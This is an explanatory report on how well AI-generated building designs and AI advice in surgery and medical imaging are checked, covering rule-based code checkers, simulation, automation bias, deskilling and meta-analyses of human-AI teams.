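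Qiu and colleagues tested AI models with 500 questions on Hong Kong's fire code. On the 400 multiple-choice questions, commercial models got about 80% to 90% right when told that the code was Hong Kong's. On open questions, architects and fire engineers rated the answers of five models at 57 to 66 out of 100 for accuracy. The scale was lenient, since an answer with fabricated content still earned 30 points and one that cited an irrelevant clause earned 80. Most answers had major faults. The experts rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy.

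Xiao and colleagues tested the second job. Their system, SGR-BIM, uses several language-model agents that look up clauses and query the building model. Of its answers to 137 compliance questions, 103 were fully right, 15 partly right and 19 wrong. In an error elsewhere in the test, a user asked whether the area behind a door needed two exits, and the system instead answered that the existing door was wide enough. On a smaller sample, the system got 80% of compliance questions fully right with DeepSeek-3.2 but only 43% with the older GPT-4o, so newer models may well exceed all of these figures.

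ARCHER takes the third approach. Experts write each rule as a flow chart and label each object in a sample building with the correct verdict. One agent then plans the checker, another writes it as a Python program, and a third runs it on the sample and reports the mistakes, for up to 30 rounds. The finished program gives the same verdicts each time it runs on the same design, and an engineer can read it.

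Anand and colleagues tested this on ten requirements, with 270 labelled objects in the test buildings. Average accuracy across four models was 0.47 when one agent evaluated its own program without the sample, and 0.85 with the full method. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.976. These scores come from the best version from each run, and a user without the right answers might not pick it. Escape routes were among the hardest requirements, averaging 0.83 even with the full method, because the program has to trace a path through several rooms and doors.

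A program can also apply its rules correctly to the wrong inputs. In *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model passed building data to COMcheck, the US government's rule-based checker for energy codes. The model converted units exactly, but the code's two editions round thresholds differently, so 25,000 square feet in one corresponds to 2,300 square metres in the other. A building of 2,310 square metres is above the metric threshold but falls below the 25,000-square-foot threshold after exact conversion.

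Once a checker has flagged a fault, someone has to repair it without creating another, and AI models are not yet dependable at this either. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham et al., 2026) tested AI models on 100 tasks that included creating, changing and deleting parts of building models. The best result was 50.2%, and some of the correct outputs came from flawed reasoning.

### Why a false pass is worse than a false alarm

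A false pass is more serious than a false alarm because the builder may construct the fault and people may live with it for decades, while a false alarm takes some of an architect's time to check a door that has no fault. The accuracy scores for SGR-BIM and ARCHER count both errors equally.

A worse checker can have higher accuracy. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors and 20 of them break a rule. A checker that misses 10% of the bad doors and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones makes two false passes and 49 false alarms, so it is right 94.9% of the time. A program that passes every door misses all 20 bad doors but is right 98% of the time.

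A missing verdict can also amount to a false pass. In an example from Anand and colleagues, a column that sticks into a parking bay makes the program's measurement fail, so the program returns no verdict for that bay. Their score counts this as an error, but an architect who reads only a list of failures would see nothing wrong.

False alarms are easier to measure than false passes, because researchers can try a checker on plenty of real buildings. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026) set a test of room proportions to reject 5% of real Chinese apartments. The same test rejected 33.7% of plans from the generator House-GAN++. One real home that failed, from a Swiss collection, had a kitchen 1.3 metres wide. Shao's tests don't cover circulation or the clear width of doors, so a pass is little evidence that people could escape safely. To measure false passes, researchers would need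 plans with known, dangerous faults, most of which they would have to plant.

### Rules that need judgement

A program can test a width, an area or a number of doors, but it can test whether smoke ventilation is "adequate" only after someone decides what would be enough in that building. Even a numeric limit can be ambiguous. One of ARCHER's test doors has an arched opening, 1.84 metres high at the sides and 2.28 metres at the top, and the minimum is 2 metres. The expected verdict is "manual check", which sends the door to a person.

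Experts also disagree. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of their 100 open questions from the human ratings because the experts' scores differed too much, and they note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways. The remaining questions are probably easier to judge than those an architect meets in practice.

Many codes also allow an alternative solution if the designer can show, usually with a simulation, that it is as safe as the standard one, and the authority accepts it. For example, a tall atrium might have less smoke extraction than the code prescribes if people can still get out in time. Checking the atrium against the standard figure would only flag a difference that everyone already knows about.

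### Structural and fire simulation

Simulation checks a design by calculating how the building would behave instead of comparing it with a rule. A structural program works out how loads pass through the frame and how far each part bends. The calculation is the same whether a person or a design generator placed the columns.

A structural analysis applies only to the structure modelled in the program. ICE's *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes an eight-storey building in which several columns were missing from drawings generated from a building model, and nobody noticed before construction. (CROSS is a British scheme for reporting safety concerns.) If a column is left out and one 12-metre beam replaces the two 6-metre beams that would have met there, the greatest bending moment under the same load per metre is four times as large, and a beam of the same section sags 16 times as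 much. An analysis that includes the column does not show these increases.

AI can miss columns and beams when it reads drawings. The system in *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) found 92.2% of the columns and 88.6% of the beams in its test drawings. Most of the missed columns were in buildings with wings set at an angle. An engineer would have to compare the extracted frame with the drawings before trusting any analysis of it.

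The engineer also has to verify loads, supports, materials and the properties of each steel section. CROSS (2026) reported that an analysis program's own database contained wrong data for a steel section. The engineer can quickly compare the total force at the foundations with the total load, but the two would still match if a beam's stiffness were wrong. A hand calculation or a second program with its own data would be more likely to reveal that error.

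Fire simulation compares two times. The design is acceptable if

time until conditions become unsafe > time to detect the fire + time before people move + time to walk out + safety margin

Suppose smoke makes the route unsafe after 6 minutes. If detection takes 1 minute, people wait 2 minutes before moving and the walk takes 2, they get out with a minute to spare. If they wait 3½ minutes, the last of them are still inside when the route becomes unsafe. Even a flawless simulation can lead to the wrong conclusion, because the delay before people move is an assumption. The engineer has to justify that assumption, along with those about the size of the fire, the number of people and whether the fire doors are shut, then repeat the calculation with less favourable values.

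### When the same model designs and checks

Suppose a language model interprets travel distance as straight-line distance. It places the doorway in the example 6 metres up, then checks its own plan and approves it. A second copy of the model would probably do the same.

A checker that shares the designer's misreadings could miss many more violations than an independent one. Suppose 5% of plans break a rule. If an independent checker misses 10% of those, 0.5% of all plans pass with an undetected violation. If the checker shares the designer's misreading in half of the bad plans, and misses all of those and 10% of the rest, it misses 55% of the bad plans, or 2.75% of all plans. The figure of one half is invented, and none of the studies above measured how often models from one family miss the same violation.

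*A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a system in which one agent writes the analysis code and another validates it. The second agent can catch slips, but if both run on the same model, they may share its misconceptions. ARCHER's agents also share a model, but they test their program against human experts' verdicts, which gives them a source of correction outside the model.

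Agreement between two programs can also mislead. In one test, Shao's public checker reported the same first failure as a private checker on all 3,998 apartment plans. But Shao had used those plans to correct the public checker, and says the agreement "is not independent evidence".

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also had a vision-language model compare pictures of FLOORA's plans with pictures of other generators' plans and name a winner or a tie. Such comparisons don't show whether either plan is safe.

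Checking a design with a different company's AI model probably helps somewhat, but using a different method should help more. A fixed program based on the building code, a simulation and an engineer's hand calculation are unlikely to fail in the same way as a language model. If they all use the same building model, they still share its errors, so someone should check the most important inputs against the drawings or the site.

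### No known failure from an AI-generated layout

There appears to be no public report of a building failure traced to an AI-generated layout. The reporting scheme CROSS has published more than 1,000 safety reports in over twenty years, and IStructE's *What we’re learning from CROSS* lists poor checking among the recurring themes. But reporting is voluntary, and someone who reports a bad layout might not mention what software produced it.

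The absence of reported failures is mild evidence that AI layouts have not caused a run of obvious collapses. It is much weaker evidence that their escape routes are safe. Generated layouts are recent, buildings take years to complete, and architects have presumably corrected many faults along the way. A bad escape route can also go unnoticed until people need it. Suppose 1,000 occupied buildings had AI-generated layouts, 50 of them had a dangerous escape route, and one building in 500 had a serious fire each year. On average, a serious fire would occur in one of those 50 buildings about once in ten years.

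## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An architect who approves a generated plan and a surgeon who follows an overlay are both supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do this, mainly in medicine, by showing doctors deliberately wrong output and counting how often they accept it. Nobody appears to have run a similar test in architecture by planting faults in generated floor plans.

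### Automation bias and the opposite error

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, a surgeon might cut where an overlay wrongly shows a safe zone, or make an error of omission by assuming that no artery is near because a navigation system such as TruDi gave no alert.

Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, describe both forms and expect time pressure to make them worse in surgery. They also warn that a risk given to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

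Reviewers also reject correct suggestions. A reviewer who rejected everything would never follow a wrong suggestion, but would get no benefit from the AI either. An experiment therefore has to measure how reviewers respond to both correct and wrong suggestions.

### Nineteen surgeons and 71 wrong overlays

Morais, Filicori and colleagues (2026) measured how often surgeons accepted correct and wrong AI suggestions in an experiment for the journal *Surgical Endoscopy*. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), the two-phase controlled experiment involved 19 surgeons and used 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with mock AI overlays suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%.

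If accuracy means accepting correct overlays and rejecting wrong ones, these percentages fit only one set of totals of about this size:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overlays | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong overlays | 43 | 28 | 71 |

The surgeons made 231 judgements in total, fewer than the 380 there would have been if all 19 had judged an overlay on each of the 20 frames. The totals don't show whether experienced surgeons did better than junior ones.

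A surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who reviewed them. Their review reduced the share of wrong overlays from 31% of those shown to 26% of those accepted, but 37 of the 65 overlays they rejected were correct.

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. The measure of telling apart is *d*′ (d-prime):

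*d*′ = *z*(0.769) − *z*(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

The function *z* converts each acceptance rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A *d*′ of zero means that people can't tell good overlays from bad ones. Someone who accepts 90% of good overlays and 10% of bad ones has a *d*′ of about 2.6. With a *d*′ of 0.47, a surgeon shown a good overlay and a bad one side by side would pick the good one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the 231 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for *d*′ would run from about 0.1 to 0.8. The true interval is probably wider, because judgements by the same surgeon or on the same frame tend to be similar.

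The low *d*′ matters more than the high acceptance rate because it means that telling surgeons to be more suspicious would not solve the problem. If surgeons became strict enough to accept only 10% of the wrong overlays, but were no better at telling wrong overlays from correct ones, they would accept only about 21% of the correct ones. They would need better information about the anatomy to reject wrong overlays without also rejecting most of the correct ones.

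Surgeons in a real operation have more information than a still frame gives, because they can move the tissue, change the camera angle or clear more of the area before cutting. The surgeons who reviewed still frames may also have looked less carefully than usual because no patient was at risk. On the other hand, operating takes attention away from checking the overlay.

Researchers made up the errors in the overlays, so these may have differed from a real system's errors. Nearly a third of the overlays were wrong, and surgeons would probably stop using a product that failed so often. Experts also disagree about where it is safe to cut, so some of the rejected "correct" overlays may have been debatable.

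### Did the AI change anyone's mind?

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without help. A surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay might have chosen the same wrong spot alone.

In the best-known medical imaging experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

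When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists chose that category about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the correct category only about 20% and 46% of the time. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, and there were only five of them. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

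A newer mammography experiment includes the missing comparison with unaided readings, which lets researchers count the correct judgements that AI overturned. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps that highlight the areas behind its recommendation. The sessions were at least a month apart so that the radiologists would not remember the cases. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, an error small enough to be plausible.

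In an online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but the rate of automation bias was 7%, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* gives a similar, older figure from a study of a computerized diagnostic system, in which clinicians abandoned correct decisions for wrong advice in 6% of cases.

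The 60.6% in the surgical experiment measures how much wrong AI output gets past a reviewer, for whatever reason, while the 7% from pathology measures how much the AI's advice harms judgements that would otherwise have been right. A hospital deciding whether to rely on surgeons to catch an AI's mistakes needs the first kind of figure. A hospital deciding whether to use the AI at all needs the second, along with a count of the errors the AI corrected.

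In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make wrong AI advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence is poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the AI's advice. In a study of 111 beginning medical students, misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, and the students' confidence did not reliably show whether they were right, according to Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026).

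### What the AI leaves unmarked

Errors of omission are harder to study because the reviewer has no suggestion to accept or reject. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that image readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer. Marks elsewhere on an image can draw attention away from an unmarked fault, and an image with no marks can seem to need no further checking.

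The evidence on surgical overlays is mixed. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* describes a randomized study in which surgeons watched videos of real operations, with or without overlays from the Japanese system EUREKA, and recorded any injury they noticed. In one video, the share who noticed the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the confidence interval ran from −7.4 to 20.8, so the overlay could have helped a lot or done slight harm.

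The result also differed by skill. Surgeons without a Japanese qualification in keyhole surgery noticed the injury more often with the overlay. Among qualified surgeons, 70.4% noticed it with the overlay and 84.6% without. That difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers call it speculative that overlays distract experts or disrupt how they search a picture. The explanation is plausible, though, because experts already know where to look, so colour on the wrong tissue could disrupt their search more than a less skilled surgeon's.

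Screening provides better evidence because it involves far more people. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by ordinary double reading or with support from AI, which sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. If radiologists had assumed that unmarked mammograms were clear, they would have missed cancers that surfaced before the next screening. According to Sánchez, such cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial rules out a large rise in missed cancers. However, researchers had tested this AI system thoroughly and the programme's readers were trained, which is a better starting point than most surgical overlays have.

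Architects face the same problem with automatically generated drawings. Nothing in the eight-storey building's drawings showed that columns were missing, so a reviewer would have had to remember that they belonged there.

### Design fixation

A designer can also follow a machine's proposal without believing it is right. Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to an example, including its faults, after seeing it. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, gave engineering designers a problem with or without a sample solution. Those who saw the sample used its features more often, even features the instructions had ruled out.

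AI images can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch characters for a chatbot after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. This may be because people described the example in their prompts and so got back variations on it.

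Nobody seems to have measured fixation in experienced architects working with floor plans. The students and young professionals who worked with Zhong and colleagues' assistant accepted every suggestion for the community centre, but they may have done so because the suggestions were good. A test of fixation would have to put a flaw in the first plan, such as a long dead-end corridor, and compare how often it appears in the final designs of architects who saw that plan and those who didn't.

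Fixation on the generated design is a problem even for architects who check carefully. An architect may spot a dead-end corridor and add a door at the end of it without ever considering a building that has no corridor. This fixes the fault, but the most important decision, whether to have a corridor at all, still comes from the generator.

### Why quiet supervision weakens attention

Watching for rare events is hard even when each event is easy to see. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and respond when it jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Long monitoring takes effort, and attention tends to drift when little happens on the screen.

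Rarity itself makes errors harder to catch, because people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Missing rare errors can even be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer can tell good output from bad fairly well, with a *d*′ of 2, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible overall. If 30% of the AI's output is wrong, this reviewer catches about 72% of the errors. If the AI improves until only 1% is wrong, the same reviewer catches about 10%, because most output that looks wrong is now correct.

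The better AI is still safer, because about nine wrong outputs per 1,000 get past the reviewer, compared with 85 before. But the reviewer now contributes almost nothing, and a safety case that assumes a 72% catch rate would be badly wrong. If the reviewer treats a missed error as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the catch rate rises to about 57%, but the reviewer also raises about 34 needless objections per 1,000 outputs. A surgeon might tolerate that many interruptions during planning, but not during an operation.

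Trust in an AI system also makes reviewers more likely to miss its errors. *The digital scalpel* compares surgery with aviation, where autopilots made flying much safer but pilots who relied heavily on them lost manual skill and situational awareness. As a system proves more reliable, people check it less often and become less prepared to take over when it fails.

A surgeon's attention is particularly likely to lapse when supervising a robot. If the robot worked for half an hour in each operation and needed help once in 20 operations, the surgeon would watch for about ten hours between problems and then have seconds to respond. Approving each cut gives the surgeon something to do, but approval can also become a habit.

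### The Polish colonoscopy study

Relying on AI might also weaken a person's ability to work without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the folded lining of the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools draw a box around anything that resembles one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in 1,443 patients at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Human-AI Coevolution, an online list of research. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for this drop is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

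But the study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. The results with AI give some reason to suspect this. According to Scimex, doctors using the tool after its introduction found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% they had found without it. If the tool helps, either the loss of skill was larger than the help, or adenomas had become harder to find for everyone. (The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be chance.)

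Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, thinks the result casts doubt on earlier trials in which AI raised detection. Doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without AI because they were used to having it, which would exaggerate its benefit. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) replied that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked unaided in each trial had used AI before. Omar Ahmad of University College London was more convinced. In an editorial published with the study, he called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence of skill erosion", according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

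Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he suspected over-reliance was partly responsible. Doctors used to waiting for a box to appear might have searched less actively without one. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without the tool, while a real loss of skill would take longer to repair. Researchers could distinguish the two by following the doctors after removing the tool completely.

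A Norwegian study found no such decline. Life reports that it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance. This is probably the trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. In one of the trials that Sánchez reviews, much of AI's benefit came from finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. Doctors could therefore have become worse at finding the smallest growths without much effect on the Norwegian measure.

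These studies do not establish the size of the effect. They concern a visual search that doctors repeat many times a week, while surgery also requires manual skill. Velicki and colleagues write that AI has not yet been shown to erode manual skill in heart surgery, but they consider it a plausible risk. The risk may be greatest for trainees, who could learn to follow a coloured zone without learning to find the duct.

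### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A surgeon could mark the intended cut before switching on the overlay. An architect could sketch a plan before opening the generator, which might also reduce fixation.

There is little evidence that doctors make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In a trial of 70 American doctors working on written cases, those who got the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion averaged 82%, according to Life. A group with conventional sources averaged 75%. The order made little difference, but the trial does not isolate the cases where the AI was wrong, which are where judging first should help most.

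Having surgeons judge before they see the AI's answer can make errors harder to correct in the operations where they need help. Surgeons who had mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct overlooked contrary evidence on most of their routine X-rays. If they had first marked the wrong duct, they might have defended that choice even harder against a correct warning. Surgeons should probably state which structure they plan to cut and what evidence rules out the alternatives, instead of only pointing to a spot.

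*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often the AI led clinicians to change a correct decision to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. Without those records, the hospital can't tell a reviewer who catches errors from one who approves everything.

### Showing uncertainty and explanations

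Designers could have the system show how uncertain it is, so that people know when to look harder. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists this as a possible remedy, along with explaining the AI's reasoning. However, if an overlay has ten errors and shows low confidence in only six, the surgeon may well catch more of those six, but the other four will look safer than they would if the overlay didn't show confidence at all.

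Explanations have the same weakness. A heatmap shows which part of the picture influenced the AI, but not whether its conclusion is right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap does not prevent over-reliance. In the study of beginning medical students, misleading explanations did harm. An explanation is more useful if the reader can check it independently, as with the yes-or-no items in You and colleagues' checklist.

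### Training on known failures

General teaching about AI does not seem to be enough to help reviewers catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. All the physicians appear to have had the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

More specific training might work better. A surgeon who has seen twenty cases in which an overlay coloured the wrong duct knows what to look for, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not teach. Velicki and colleagues recommend simulations with wrong prompts, corrupted data, lost navigation and conflicts between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds, but they do not claim to have tested this training. It also requires developers to know how their system fails, which can change with each software update.

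Planting errors would also address the problem that real errors are rare. Airports add fake images of weapons to luggage scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. Reviewers of building plans could similarly receive plans with known faults among the genuine ones, as long as someone removed the faulty plans afterwards. This would also show what share of the planted faults each reviewer catches. It would be unsafe, however, to show a surgeon false overlays during a real operation.

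### A second reader

A second reviewer helps much less if neither reviewer can tell good output from bad. Suppose two surgeons judge each overlay independently, with the acceptance rates that Morais and colleagues found, and the team follows only overlays that both accept. The team would then follow 37% of wrong overlays instead of 61%, but also only 59% of correct ones instead of 77%. Wrong overlays would still make up about 22% of those accepted, compared with 26% for one surgeon. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both surgeons would see the same picture and could be misled by the same illusion.

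A reviewer with different information is more valuable than a second reviewer looking at the same screen. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a test in which surgeons rated language models' written answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios, then saw reference answers by experts. They changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way. The task involved text, not anatomy, but it suggests that surgeons overlook errors in plausible answers until they have something reliable to compare them with. That could be an X-ray of the bile ducts read by someone who doesn't know what the surgeon expects to see, or an engineer's own calculation for a building.

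### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI is the most direct way to preserve unaided skill, and the easiest to check. Velicki and colleagues consider the critical test of training to be whether performance persists without the guidance. If a department used videos with known anatomy to test every few months how well each surgeon recognizes the ducts unaided, it would notice a decline before the AI failed in an operation.

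No study here shows that such practice prevents a decline, or how much practice a surgeon would need. The Polish doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Unaided practice on patients can also deprive them of AI's benefits. In two randomized trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points. Simulators and recorded operations avoid this problem, but finding a duct on a video is easier than finding it while also controlling the instruments.

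## Whether human-AI teams outperform people or AI alone

A reviewer who misses many of an AI system's errors may still do better work with the system than without it. Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an AI together outperform the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the team must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

Suppose surgeons identify a duct correctly on 80 of 100 images by themselves and on 86 with an AI system's help. A study that compares only these two arms would show a gain of six images. But if the AI alone would have been right on 91, the surgeons and AI together got five fewer right than the AI would have by itself. To detect this, a study needs a third arm, AI alone, with all three arms scored on similar cases against the same answers.

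Some studies cannot include an AI-alone arm because the AI can do only part of the task. In gallbladder surgery, for example, a model that displays an overlay can outline a duct unaided but cannot remove the gallbladder. Surgical researchers can therefore test for synergy, meaning that the team outperforms both the surgeon and the AI alone, only in the parts of an operation that the AI could do by itself.

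### 106 experiments up to mid-2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They required all three arms, and only 74 of the 5,126 papers in their initial search met this and their other criteria. To compare different kinds of score, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

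*g* = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation of the scores

The teams did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than the better party, human or AI, working alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 74% of people working alone but only about 41% of the better party's scores. Malone calls this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

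Part of the shortfall may come from comparing the team with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone. When the two are about equally good, the higher scorer in a small experiment was probably a little lucky, so the team has to beat a slightly inflated score. This is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because it was largest where the AI was clearly better than the person.

Teams performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone when choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but not when creating content such as text or images (*g* = 0.19). The data show that teams did better at creating than at deciding, relative to that baseline, but they do not establish synergy in creating content, where the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

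Human-AI teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

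On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images for the team to reach 90% accuracy. On the hotel reviews, people changed right answers to wrong ones four more times per 100 reviews than they changed wrong answers to right ones. To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

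These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the AI systems in the experiments were not generative. The results were also changing during the period studied. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

The results also provide little evidence about spatial work. Vaccaro and colleagues did not record whether a task was spatial, but about 85% of their results came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. Such tasks can require perceiving shape, as in classifying birds, but not deciding where to cut. At most about 15% of the results can therefore have involved outlining an organ, arranging rooms or similar work.

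### Newer experiments and the chance to learn

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI. AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers, and they will add new studies as these appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

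Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than the total suggests. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent agreed with the first on 83% of decisions about which full papers to include.

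Still, a nearly separate set of experiments with newer AI shows the same pattern. A better model improves the team's score, but it also improves the score of the AI working alone, which the team has to beat.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the newer analysis, which has more data, this division of labour is associated with more augmentation and more synergy. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

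A different criticism is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn which cases the AI handled reliably. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

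Synergy was somewhat higher with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), though the difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger among experiments in which the AI explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

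If synergy between people and AI depends on feedback about outcomes, it is hard to achieve in surgery and architecture. In one study of bile duct injuries, most of the surgeons finished the operation without suspecting an injury. An architect may never learn that a different layout would have worked better. Simulators and recorded operations with known anatomy could provide the missing feedback.

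### When a reviewer makes the answer better

A short formula shows how a reviewer can make a good AI system less accurate. Suppose the reviewer looks at each AI output and either accepts it or rejects it and works out another answer. The team's accuracy is

*T* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *w* × *q* − *a* × *r* × (1 − *q*)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *w* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, *r* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *q* is the probability that the reviewer's own answer is right after a rejection. The second term adds the wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the third subtracts the right outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong answers.

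In an experiment by Morais and colleagues, surgeons judging mock overlays rejected 39.4% of the wrong ones and 23.1% of the right ones, so *w* = 0.394 and *r* = 0.231. We have to assume a value for *q*, here 0.8, and we also assume that the surgeon would be right 80% of the time without AI.

If the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 images, the surgeon rejects about 39 of the 100 wrong outputs and corrects 32 of them. But the surgeon rejects about 208 of the 900 correct outputs and changes 42 of those to wrong answers. The team ends up with 890 right answers, ten fewer than the AI alone.

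| AI alone | Person alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Worse than the person |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Worse than the person |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | Synergy |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Synergy |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Augmentation only |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Augmentation only |

The surgeon and AI together outperform either alone only when the AI's accuracy is between about 0.76 and 0.87. With a less accurate AI, the surgeon accepts so many of its errors that working alone would be better. With a more accurate AI, there are so few errors to correct that the surgeon introduces more than they fix. The team's gain is largest when the AI is as accurate as the surgeon, but even then it is less than three percentage points.

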